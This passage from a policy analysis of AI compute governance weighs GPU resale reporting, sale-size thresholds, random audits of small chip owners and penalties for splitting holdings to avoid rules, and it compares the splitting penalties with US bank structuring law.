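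Reporting resales would keep sellers' records accurate for longer. The time this takes depends largely on what counts as one sale. At two hours per notice, a university that replaced 40 to 60 GPUs in a quarter would spend 80 to 120 hours if it reported every chip separately, or 10 to 16 hours if the chips were in eight-GPU servers and it reported each server. A minimum of one H100-equivalent per sale would exempt people who sell a single used gaming card, but a seller could split a larger sale into smaller ones to stay below it.

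Random audits help against splitting because each additional owner is another chance to be caught. If officials audit 5% of small owners a year, the chance that they visit at least one of ten owners during a 146-day run is about 18%. If 20 owners held eight chips each, it would be about 33%. With 10,000 small owners, the guess used earlier for a national register, officials would make 500 visits a year. If each visit cost the owner between $480 and $3,840 in staff time, the average across all small owners would be only $24 to $192 a year, though an audited firm would bear the whole cost of its visit.

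But if small holders are completely exempt, officials have no list from which to draw a random sample, so audits would require at least seller reports or short declarations. An auditor who only counted chips would also find nothing wrong with any of the ten owners. To detect the joint run, the auditor would have to examine network connections or job records, which would bring back much of the intrusion the exemption was supposed to avoid.

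Penalties for deliberately splitting up chips to evade the rules place no routine duty on honest owners. The draft agreement's clause against such splitting is one model, and American banking law is another with a longer record. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up deposits to avoid the report is a crime. The Internal Revenue Service used this law to seize money from small businesses, and in 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money had come from legal sources in 91% of the cases it sampled. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from an illegal source or deposits made to hide another crime.

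A firm that stopped at 16 H100s to avoid paperwork would be in a similar position to those depositors. If the law treated that as evasion, small owners would need legal advice about ordinary purchases. Congress could avoid this by punishing people who combine exempt holdings for a prohibited training run, but not those who merely stay below the threshold. Such cases would be harder to prosecute, because prosecutors would have to prove what the machines did together instead of just counting them.
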